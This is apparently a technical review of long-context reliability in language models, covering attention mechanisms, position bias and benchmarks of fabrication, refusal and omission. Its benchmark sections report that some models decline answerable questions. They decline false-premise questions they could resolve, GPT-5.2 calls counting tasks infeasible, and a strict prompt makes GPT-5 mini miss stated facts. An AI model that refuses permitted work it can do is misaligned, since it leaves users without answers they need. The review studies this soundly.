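with τ chosen so that the weights add up to one. In the example of the seal date, the relevant token receives the whole weight whenever D is at least one, however long the log is. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used a more general version called entmax, with a sharpness that adapts to the length of the input. They trained a small model on sequences of 64 tokens to recall which values belonged to which keys, and it was 95.3 percent accurate at 65,000 tokens. So the theorem about softmax does not apply to every model that uses attention.

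If attention can give a passage a weight of exactly zero, the evidence gets no weight at all when a lookalike outscores it by enough. A fixed shortlist can also leave out evidence, because nobody knows in advance how many passages a question needs. The 23 trips of pump 7 could be spread over more blocks of text than the model is allowed to keep. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the scores determine how many blocks to keep. Its models matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75 percent of the input.

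Other remedies target attention that goes to no useful text. A softmax head must distribute all its weight even when no text is relevant, and it usually puts that weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reviews earlier measurements of a 15-billion-parameter model that sent 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token. A gate that allows a head to output nothing cut this to 4.8 percent. The gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without the gate. Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window, uses such gates in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size running summary.

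Training can also shift attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a training method that raised the share of attention on the content of an agent's record from 13.5 to 41.4 percent, measured on one sample of 4,096 tokens. The added attention may not fall on the relevant part of that content.

### Why the middle suffers

Dilution alone does not explain the U-shaped curve in the position experiments, because the formula is the same for a token on page 143 as for one on page 1. Some explanations attribute the curve to the model's architecture.

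A toy model with three tokens, A, B and C, shows how early tokens gain influence. Causal masking limits each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens, and in this model each token divides its attention equally among them. After one layer, B is half A and half B, and C is an equal mix of all three. After a second layer, C is 61 percent A, 28 percent B and 11 percent C. A's share grows because A reaches C both directly and through B.

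Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to what the token already held instead of replacing it. If the old and new content have equal weight, C ends up as 32 percent A, 24 percent B and 44 percent C, so the middle token, B, now has the least influence.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, developed this reasoning into a theory and compared it with real models. They measured how much weight each layer's output has relative to the old content, and used these measurements to predict how much each input token influences the next word. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average gap between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap rose to 0.62 when they left out the residual connections, and to 0.60 when they used the equal mix from the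 toy example. Many models mark position with encodings that favour nearby tokens, which adds to the influence of the latest text.

Chowdhury objects that the theory is partly circular, because the measurements come from trained models and may reflect what those models learned in training. His own derivation, which assumes random weights, closely matched an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, where the influence curve was already U-shaped. After training, the curve kept its overall shape but gained spikes where one document ended and another began.

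Both theories concern influence, which is how much a small change to a token changes the output. Neither measures whether the model answers correctly. Herasimchyk and colleagues also ran most of their tests on inputs of only 256 tokens. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that no one has proved that masking and residual connections produce the curve in every case. For example, the advantage of early tokens depends on their effects not cancelling out across layers and inputs.

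The rival explanation is that the U-shaped curve comes from training. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning. Those trained to repeat only the last few words, up to seven, favoured the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks developed the U-shaped curve, but a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained the same way recalled the list almost perfectly.

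So the same architecture can give different accuracy curves after different training, and a larger model can have almost no dip. This is evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine which facts a model misses. But the explanation based on training also depends on architecture. Among models trained to repeat the whole list, a recurrent network, which reads in one direction, favoured the beginning, while T5, whose encoder can look both ways, had a flat curve. Architecture most plausibly creates a bias that training strengthens or weakens, which would fit the shallow curves of large current models.

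The role of attention sinks is less settled. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, the advantage of early words disappeared, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled less of the whole list. But removing sinks may not flatten the curve, because Rizwan and colleagues found that sinks and position bias changed independently in tiny models of about one million parameters. Their gates also did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks, so these models may be too small to settle the question.

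Longer inputs can also reduce reliability more when a question depends on the order of items. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, compared two puzzles with the same structure. In one, the model had to count back a given number of places, and in the other it had to find a matching letter. Models could solve the matching puzzle on much longer inputs than the counting one. This suggests that as a log grows, a model should remain more reliable at finding the entry about pump 4's seal than the entry six places before the last.

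### Missing the evidence and inventing an answer

Dilution cannot be the only reason longer inputs reduce accuracy, because accuracy also fell in the masked-padding experiments, where the padding received no attention.

The formula also explains little about fabrication. If dilution hides the entry for the seal on pump 4, the model could report that it found no date or supply a false one, and the formula predicts the missed entry equally well in both cases. BlockSearch doesn't help to distinguish them, because it must always output a code and can't indicate that no document fits.

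The generator is a harder case still because the log never mentions one, so there is no relevant token whose weight could shrink. A longer log can only add near matches, such as load tests on the pumps, and softmax always gives them some weight. Yet a head can put most of its weight on the first token when nothing matches, and a gated head can output almost nothing. Either behavior could signal that the information is absent. Whether the model's answer then reflects that signal or gives a made-up date depends on what its training rewarded.

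## How often models invent answers about long documents

Researchers can't predict from the attention formula whether a model will admit that it found nothing, so they test this by asking about things the documents don't contain. An absent-fact question is about a detail missing from the input, such as the date of the last generator test, which isn't in the pump log. A false-premise question includes a misstated detail for the model to confirm. For example, the manager might ask whether the crew replaced the seal on pump 4 on 21 March 2021, when the date in the log is 12 March.

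In the largest study, at 32,000 tokens, open models from late 2025 invented answers to between 1 and 78 percent of questions about facts the document didn't contain, depending on the model. Most of them did so more often at 128,000 tokens. The best models tested since then almost never invent an answer, even at 200,000 tokens. Some current models instead report that information is missing when it is in the document.

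### Documents generated from known facts

To recognise an invented answer, a tester must be sure that nothing in the documents supports it. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, ensured this by setting the facts first. His method is called RIKER, for Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating, and has four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties, dates and amounts, and records the relationships between them.
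2. Templates turn the database into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The tone, the order of sections and the stock phrases vary, but no language model writes any of the text.
3. The program generates questions and works out the answers from the database.
4. Software compares each response with the answer key.

The same characters appear across the documents. An agent who closed a lease also files field reports and receives evaluations, so a question can require the model to combine several documents.

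Four of the twelve question types ask for a fact from a single document. Six require the model to count, add up, compare or list things across documents, or to work with dates. The last two are absent-fact questions, which ask about people who appear nowhere in the collection or details that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The missing people's names come from an unused part of the same pool as the names in the documents, so they look just as plausible.

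RIKER counts any wrong answer to an absent-fact question as a fabrication, but some of these answers are probably misattributions. For example, a model might give a real pet deposit from a different lease. The published rates don't separate the two errors.

Many of the questions also include a format instruction, such as to reply with only a number. When the document doesn't contain the fact asked for, that instruction would make a model more likely to invent a number. A user who asks the question without one might get a more cautious answer.

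The first study had too few absent-fact questions to measure fabrication well at short lengths, with only about 11 among the 110 questions at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next, an open model from Alibaba, appeared to fabricate 40.9 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens and only 9.6 percent at 128,000. Roig attributed this to the small number of questions. When he asked many more, the rate at 32,000 tokens was 7 percent.

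### The 172-billion-token study

In a study published in March 2026, Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He ran each one eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. The runs used 172 billion tokens in total.

The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, in percent. A dash means the model was not built for inputs of that length.

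| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 43.06 | 34.44 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35 | 28.33 | – |

These figures are best cases, because a user wouldn't know in advance which temperature suits a model. Even so, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions at 32,000 tokens.

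Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers rose in 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths and fell in seven. The largest falls were in weak models. Llama 3.2 1B answered only about 15 percent of single-document questions correctly even at the shorter length. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small both became much worse at finding facts as the input grew, so they may have replied "unknown" more often to all questions. The rate for GLM 4.7, a better model, also fell at first but then more than quadrupled by 200,000 tokens.

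Small changes in the table may be noise, because each length has its own documents and questions. In his first study, Roig asked ten models four sets of 150 questions about facts absent from the same 128,000-token collection. Qwen3 Next's rate of invented answers ranged from 18.0 to 21.7 percent across the four sets, a wider range than its rise from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens in the table. These rates were also more than double the 8 percent it scored at 128,000 tokens in March. The exact rates therefore depend on the set of questions, and only large changes are safe to attribute to length.

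GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7 to 70 percent, but its accuracy on single-document questions also fell, from 95 to 58 percent, so it seems to have broken down generally instead of just inventing answers more often. GLM 4.6 and 4.7 both have context windows of about 200,000 tokens, which the longest test nearly filled. Across the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths, the best-case fabrication rate rose by a mean of 15.5 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Without the two GLM models, the mean rise was 8.6 points.

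Roig also reports that no model stayed below 10 percent at 200,000 tokens. This is partly because four of the five models that were below 10 percent at 128,000 tokens did not support the longer input. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, rose to 10.25 percent.

Temperature often made little difference to fabrication, and no single setting was best for every model. Fabrication was lowest at temperature zero in 47 percent of the combinations of model, length and hardware, and at one of the three higher temperatures in the rest. Temperature had more effect on how often a model repeated itself until it reached the output limit. Most models never did this at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000, Llama 3.1 8B did it in 14 percent of responses at temperature zero and 2 percent at temperature one. Many developers set the temperature to zero for factual work, but with long inputs this can make some models fail to answer.

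### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent others, as Llama 3.1 70B does. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5 percent of single-document questions correctly at its best setting, about the same as Llama's 90.2 percent. But GLM invented answers to only 3.4 percent of questions about facts missing from the documents, while Llama invented answers to 49.5 percent even at its best setting.

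Model size does not explain why some models fabricate more than others. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated answers 40 percent of the time, the 70-billion model 50 percent, and the 405-billion model 27 percent. Roig concludes that the tendency to fabricate comes from training. That is plausible, since models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, but he did not compare training methods.

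In June, Lewis (2026) extended the test to 91 model versions in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Many of the figures for older models match Roig's almost exactly, so this is not an independent check on his study. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, changed from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The correct answer to an absent-fact question is that the information is missing.

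| Model | Single-document facts | Combining documents | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 99.1 → 95.4 | 98.4 → 91.7 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.1 → 92.1 | 98.3 → 94.3 | 98.4 → 99.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 99.7 → 97.2 | 98.0 → 93.2 | 71.6 → 67.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, with reasoning | 94.6 → 89.8 | 97.3 → 74.3 | 98.0 → 94.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 92.5 → 85.9 | 53.7 → 37.1 | 30.1 → 13.2 |
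| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 92.4 → 81.7 | 93.4 → 60.7 | 85.8 → 72.4 |

Two models in the table, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4, gave wrong answers to fewer than 1 percent of absent-fact questions at 200,000 tokens. Of the 54 versions tested at that length, 18 were wrong less than 10 percent of the time. Models can therefore do better on long documents than the 10 percent floor that Roig found in March for the models he tested.

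Qwen3.6-27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super show an even wider gap than Llama 3.1 70B between finding facts that are in a document and declining to answer about facts that aren't. Qwen3.6-27B was the best of all the models at finding single facts, yet it answered about a third of the questions about absent facts at 200,000 tokens. With reasoning turned off, Nemotron 3 Super found 86 percent of the facts that were present but got 87 percent of the questions about absent facts wrong.

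Turning reasoning on cut Nemotron's error rate on absent facts from 87 to 6 percent at the same length. GPT-5.4 also did better with reasoning, scoring 98.4 percent at 32,000 tokens compared with 84.1 percent without it. But reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score at 32,000 tokens from 85.6 to 71.6 percent. For some models, then, the reasoning setting, which a user may never look at, affects accuracy more than the length of the archive does.

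Scores fell most on questions that combine documents as the input grew. Across the 54 versions, the average loss between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens was about 22 points on these questions, 10 points on single-document facts and 7 points on absent facts. Length is only part of the reason, because the larger collection also had more to count, with 60 leases instead of 10 in Roig's first study. But the manager's log also has more to count as it grows, so a model is likely to miscount pump 7's trips before it gets the seal date wrong.

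All the RIKER results come from a partnership between Kamiwaza, an enterprise AI company where Roig works, and Signal65, a research and consulting firm where Lewis works. Signal65 supplied the computing power for Roig's studies and published the June results with Kamiwaza. It also advises technology companies, including those named in its report, although it states that none of its employees hold equity in them. The results may not apply to messier documents, because the test documents have no scanning errors or contradictory records, and a log that several crews kept over many years would have both. The March study included no closed models, and the June study added only some of OpenAI's, so neither covers Claude, Gemini or the strongest models of late 2026.

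### No inventions, but many refusals

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested newer Claude and Gemini models on longer inputs and found no fabrication. The text was a made-up encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, generated from templates by a program. Eliav cut it to six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and laid it out as plain lines, prose, tables or formatted lists.

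The models answered three kinds of questions, with 20 of each kind at each length. Recall questions asked for a stated fact, such as the name of a system's star. False-premise questions gave a wrong figure and asked whether it was right. Absent-fact questions asked for a fact that the encyclopedia does not contain. Each model answered every question three times in each layout. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six lengths, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models were tested only up to 128,000 tokens.

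Across 5,760 responses to absent-fact questions, no model invented an answer. Eliav found only 19 responses in the whole experiment in which a model agreed with a false premise.

At up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 percent of recall questions correctly in every layout. Beyond that, accuracy fell for some models and depended heavily on layout. Sonnet 5 scored between 85 and 97 percent at 256,000 tokens and between 67 and 87 percent at 512,000. Gemini stayed at 90 percent or above. Haiku scored 82 to 87 percent at 128,000 tokens in three of the layouts, but only 38 percent when the text was in plain lines. No layout was best for every model, or even for one model at every length.

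What rose most was the share of false-premise questions that the models declined to answer (in percent):

| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
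| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

Trouble finding the facts was only part of why the models declined to answer. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku answered nearly all the recall questions correctly but declined 70 percent of the false-premise ones. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered about three quarters of the recall questions but declined almost four fifths of the false-premise ones. A manager who asks such a model when the crew replaced the seal might get the right date, but be told there isn't enough information when asking whether it was 21 March.

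To check whether harder questions were causing the rise in refusals, Eliav also asked the 20 questions from the shortest version at every length. Refusals rose on those too, but the facts behind them were always at the very start of the text, so a position effect could have contributed. Eliav suggests, but did not test, that refusals may have risen because developers now penalise confident wrong answers in training, which would teach a model to decline when it is unsure.

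The refusals make the absence of fabrication harder to interpret. The correct response to a question about an absent fact is to decline, so, as Eliav also points out, a model that declines everything gets full marks on these questions. This is a minor problem at the shorter lengths, where the models answered almost every recall question and usually corrected the false premises, so they could evidently tell present facts from missing ones. Sonnet 5's perfect score on absent facts at 512,000 tokens is much weaker evidence of that ability.

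The two benchmarks also give different results for similar models. In Lewis's results, Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, run without reasoning, answered about 9 to 13 percent of absent-fact questions wrongly at 128,000 tokens. Eliav's two Qwen models, which were the same sizes and also ran without reasoning, invented nothing. The difference may come from the questions. Every solar system in the encyclopedia has the same list of attributes, so a detail missing from one is probably missing from all of them. In RIKER, other leases do have a pet deposit, so the model can give a real figure from one of those.

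The pump log contains both situations. The question about the generator is closer to Eliav's. But if one repair is unsigned and hundreds of others are signed, the model could wrongly answer with a name from another repair, so the RIKER rates are the better guide.

### Telling a model not to make things up

Many developers try to prevent fabrication with an instruction in the prompt. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the downsides of such an instruction. They inserted made-up facts into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of novels of about two million tokens, and summarised parts of the text to produce versions of different lengths. Four models then answered 30 questions about each version. Some questions asked for a fact stated in the text, some required an inference from the facts, and some had no answer in the text.

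The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer if the text did not state one. The second prompt added that the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was neither stated nor implied. It also prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up."

The lengths ranged from 10 to 100 percent of each model's window. The table gives averages over all lengths, then the results for a full window (in percent):

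| Model (window) | Added instruction | Stated facts found, all lengths | Stated facts found, full window | Answers invented, all lengths | Answers invented, full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (272K) | no | 96.4 | 89.0 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 mini (272K) | yes | 90.3 | 72.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (128K) | no | 99.4 | 99.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (128K) | yes | 98.7 | 97.0 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
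| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1M) | no | 98.4 | 99.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1M) | yes | 98.0 | 97.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175K) | no | 78.7 | 68.0 | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175K) | yes | 78.8 | 67.0 | 17.6 | 23.0 |

The instruction had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini. With a full context window, it cut the model's inventions from 27 to 10 percent, but it also cut the share of stated facts that the model found from 89 to 72 percent, and correct inferences from 88 to 68 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 produced fewer inventions with almost no loss of facts. The instruction did almost nothing for Gemini or Claude, so developers can't assume that adding it will work.

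Without the instruction, models invented answers at most about five percentage points more often with a full window than on average across all lengths. At a million tokens, Gemini invented answers to 14 percent of the unanswerable questions, hardly more than its average. In this test, as in most of the RIKER results, the rate of fabrication depended more on the model than on the length of the input.

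The wording of the prompts may have exaggerated the tradeoff between fewer inventions and fewer correct answers. The standard prompt practically encourages guessing, which could explain some of GPT-5 mini's inventions. The added instruction forbids assumptions right after a line that asks for inferences, so a model that follows the stricter line will make fewer correct inferences. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a softer instruction would lose fewer correct answers but allow more inventions, though they did not test one.

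GPT-5 mini's drop in score may also come from a few bad responses. The model answered all 30 questions in a single response, and each prompt was tested with only ten such responses at a full context window. If two of them answered "not mentioned" to every question, those two alone would lower its score by about 20 points.

In another part of the study, however, the researchers scattered ten facts through a full context window. When most of the facts lay near the middle, GPT-5 mini found 60 percent of them with the standard prompt and none with the added instruction, while its score on unanswerable questions rose to 100 percent. When the facts were packed more tightly around the middle, it found none with either prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a tiny probability that this collapse arose by chance, but their calculation treats ten answers from one response as ten independent trials.

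They also warn that refusals can pass for honesty, which is the same difficulty as with Eliav's perfect scores. To judge an instruction, a tester can again measure h, the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and f, the share of unanswerable ones for which it invents an answer. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the prompts without and with the instruction. Suppose that a share p of the user's questions are unanswerable, that an invented answer does c times as much harm as a missed fact, and that the answers lost to the instruction become refusals. The instruction is then worth adding if

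p · c · (f₀ − f₁) > (1 − p) · (h₀ − h₁).

For GPT-5 mini with a full window, both differences are 0.17. If one question in ten is unanswerable, the instruction is worth using only if an invented answer is more than nine times as harmful as a missed one. Averaged over all lengths, the differences are 0.157 and 0.061, and the threshold falls to about 3.5 times. This model's caution therefore does more harm when the input is longer. An invented date for a generator test could easily be nine times as harmful as a missed one, because the station may depend on that generator in a power cut. For a routine question about a shaft seal, the manager might do better without the instruction.

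## What models leave out of long inputs

A reader can check a suspected fabrication by looking for support in the source, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. Suppose the manager asks for a history of pump 4, and 20 entries in the log belong in it. If the model covers 17 of them accurately, nothing in the answer shows that the other three are missing. Only someone with the full list of 20 can find them, so a study of omission has to begin by making such a list.

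### Getting a complete list

Much of the research on omissions comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in such notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts. Where they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

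Clinicians' notes can be an incomplete reference for checking what an AI scribe left out of a consultation. Fox and colleagues audited 98 such notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56 percent of all discrepancies were missing facts. A scorer who relied on these notes would not penalize an AI scribe for omitting a fact that the clinician had also omitted.

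The researchers therefore built their lists from the transcripts. But a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so the lists also have to show which details matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed little more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, grading a different set of details with a written rubric, reached 0.66.

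### Naming the lines that are gone

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by creating the gaps themselves. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. They then gave the model the original and the shortened copy together and asked it to list the missing lines. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens.

A simple program that compares two texts would get every item right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2 percent, and GPT-4o had 42.0. The researchers also added lines about Harry Potter to the poems and the code and asked three models to find them. All three scored close to 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code, on average about 57 points better than with deletions.

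Fu and colleagues think the reason lies in attention. Attention can give a high weight to the tokens in an added line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy to weight. To detect the deletion, the model has to check each line of the original against the copy and find the one with no match.

To test the idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something (F1 in percent, without and with the marker):

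| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the markers also make the task easier. The model can go to each marker and copy the line that the original has at that point. Even with the markers, no model scored above 65 percent on code, so having nothing to attend to can't be the whole problem.

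In a version of the test where the share of deleted lines varied from none to half, input length accounted on average for 55 percent of the variation in scores on poems, 19 percent on number sequences and 8 percent on code. Models scored lower on longer poems. They also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long run of missing lines is easier to recite than many single ones, but part of the pattern comes from how F1 is calculated. A model that lists every line of the original as missing scores 67 percent if half the lines are gone and 18 percent if a tenth are.

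These models are from early 2025, and reciting deleted lines is an artificial task. Later results from Fox and colleagues are closer to real use. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes, with the notes in each pair differing by a single error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. A model acting as judge read the transcript and scored each note. Across eight judge designs, notes with an added or altered fact scored below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time. Notes with an omission scored lower only 50 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Rewording the prompt or having several judges vote did not make the detection of omissions usable.

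Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, instead of answering one open question about what was missing. One version caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of clean notes. Another caught 36.9 percent, with false alarms on 6.2 percent. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness, since physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite.

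*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance outside medicine, in lists of acceptable answers such as synonyms. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. When two items were missing, the models recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time, although they readily suggested additions to complete lists. A frontier model looked much more balanced at first, but it had become more willing to add items without getting better at finding missing ones. On lists with a definite right answer, it flagged missing items at a rate that the researchers couldn't distinguish from its false alarms.

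So if a manager asks a model whether its history of pump 4 left anything out, a "no" is weak evidence that the history is complete. All of these experiments used inputs far shorter than the pump log, though, and the weakness they found appears even with short inputs.

### Counting over the whole input

Another way to get a complete list is to ask a question with a numerical answer that depends on every item. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) does this with two kinds of material.

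The first, OOLONG-synth, consists of short items such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. For most of the datasets, an input of 128,000 tokens holds between 1,000 and 3,000 items. The model must classify each item, for instance as spam or not, then answer a question about the totals, such as which label is most common, how many messages from a given user were spam, or whether spam became more frequent after a certain date. The researchers chose items that are easy to classify one at a time.

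The second, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their counts serve as the correct answers. Without the transcripts, the best run got 6 out of 100 questions right, so the models had not simply memorised the fans' figures.

These are some of the scores, in percent:

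| Model | Short items, 8K | Short items, 32K | Short items, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Scores fall much more steeply here than on single lookups. This agrees with RIKER, where questions that combine documents also lost the most. But longer inputs here also have more items to count, and the scoring penalizes the same percentage error more heavily as the count grows. An answer that is off by k earns 0.75 to the power k, whatever the size of the count. An answer that is 2 percent too low therefore scores 0.75 when the correct count is 50, because it is off by 1, but 0.01 when the correct count is 800,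 because it is off by 16. Questions answered with a label or date don't have this problem.

Misclassified items explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every item, four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs. The models still had trouble picking out the relevant items and adding them up. The manager's question is like the labeled version, because the entries about pump 7 already state that it tripped.

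Models lost some points by giving no answer rather than a wrong count. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64 percent of the OOLONG-synth questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning. GPT-5.2 often declined on the grounds that the task was not feasible. It attempted 32 percent of questions at that length and got 52.8 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent of those right. GPT-5.2 does very well on MRCR, which tests finding one passage among similar ones, but that skill evidently doesn't carry over to tallying all of them.

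The prompt may have lowered the scores by putting the question only after the data, an order that hurt some models in the position experiments. The table also includes no models from the generation of GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may well count better. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that, for material like OOLONG-synth, a model could label each item separately and ordinary software could count the labels.

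### Checking a summary against a novel

Real summaries have no single right answer, so researchers often ask a model to judge them. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models do this as the source text gets longer. It includes 600 summaries, in Chinese and English, of novel excerpts about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries contain errors, some made by models that wrote the summaries and others added deliberately to human-written ones. The table gives four models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would score 50 percent.

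| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

The paper's conclusion that performance declines with length holds for most of the older models, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash did slightly better on the longest texts. Each of the two longer settings has only 100 summaries, so the scores are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for Claude at 100,000 tokens runs from 58 to 76 percent, which includes its score at 16,000 tokens.

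LongNovel also shows how easily a benchmark can overlook omissions. It covers eight kinds of error, including wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events, but all of them are errors in what the summary states, so a summary that skips a whole subplot can count as sound. Models sometimes marked a summary as faulty for leaving out a minor detail, and the benchmark scored that as a mistake by the model.

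### Long medical records

Wisedocs, a company that uses AI to review medical records for insurance claims, has a test called MLCR that scores what an answer leaves out. Its *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten synthetic cases, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical documents totaling 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. The questions range from the easiest, which ask for a date, to the hardest, such as why a claimant has not been able to return to work, which no single document states.

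Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version on 60 unpublished questions from the two hardest levels, three times each. Three models judge every response against an expert's answer and the record itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the scores as follows:

- A response is complete if most of the judges find that it answers every part of the question, agrees with the expert's conclusion, and names any gap in the record that the conclusion depends on.
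- It is accurate if most of the judges find no claim in it that contradicts the record.
- It passes if most of the judges each find it both complete and accurate.

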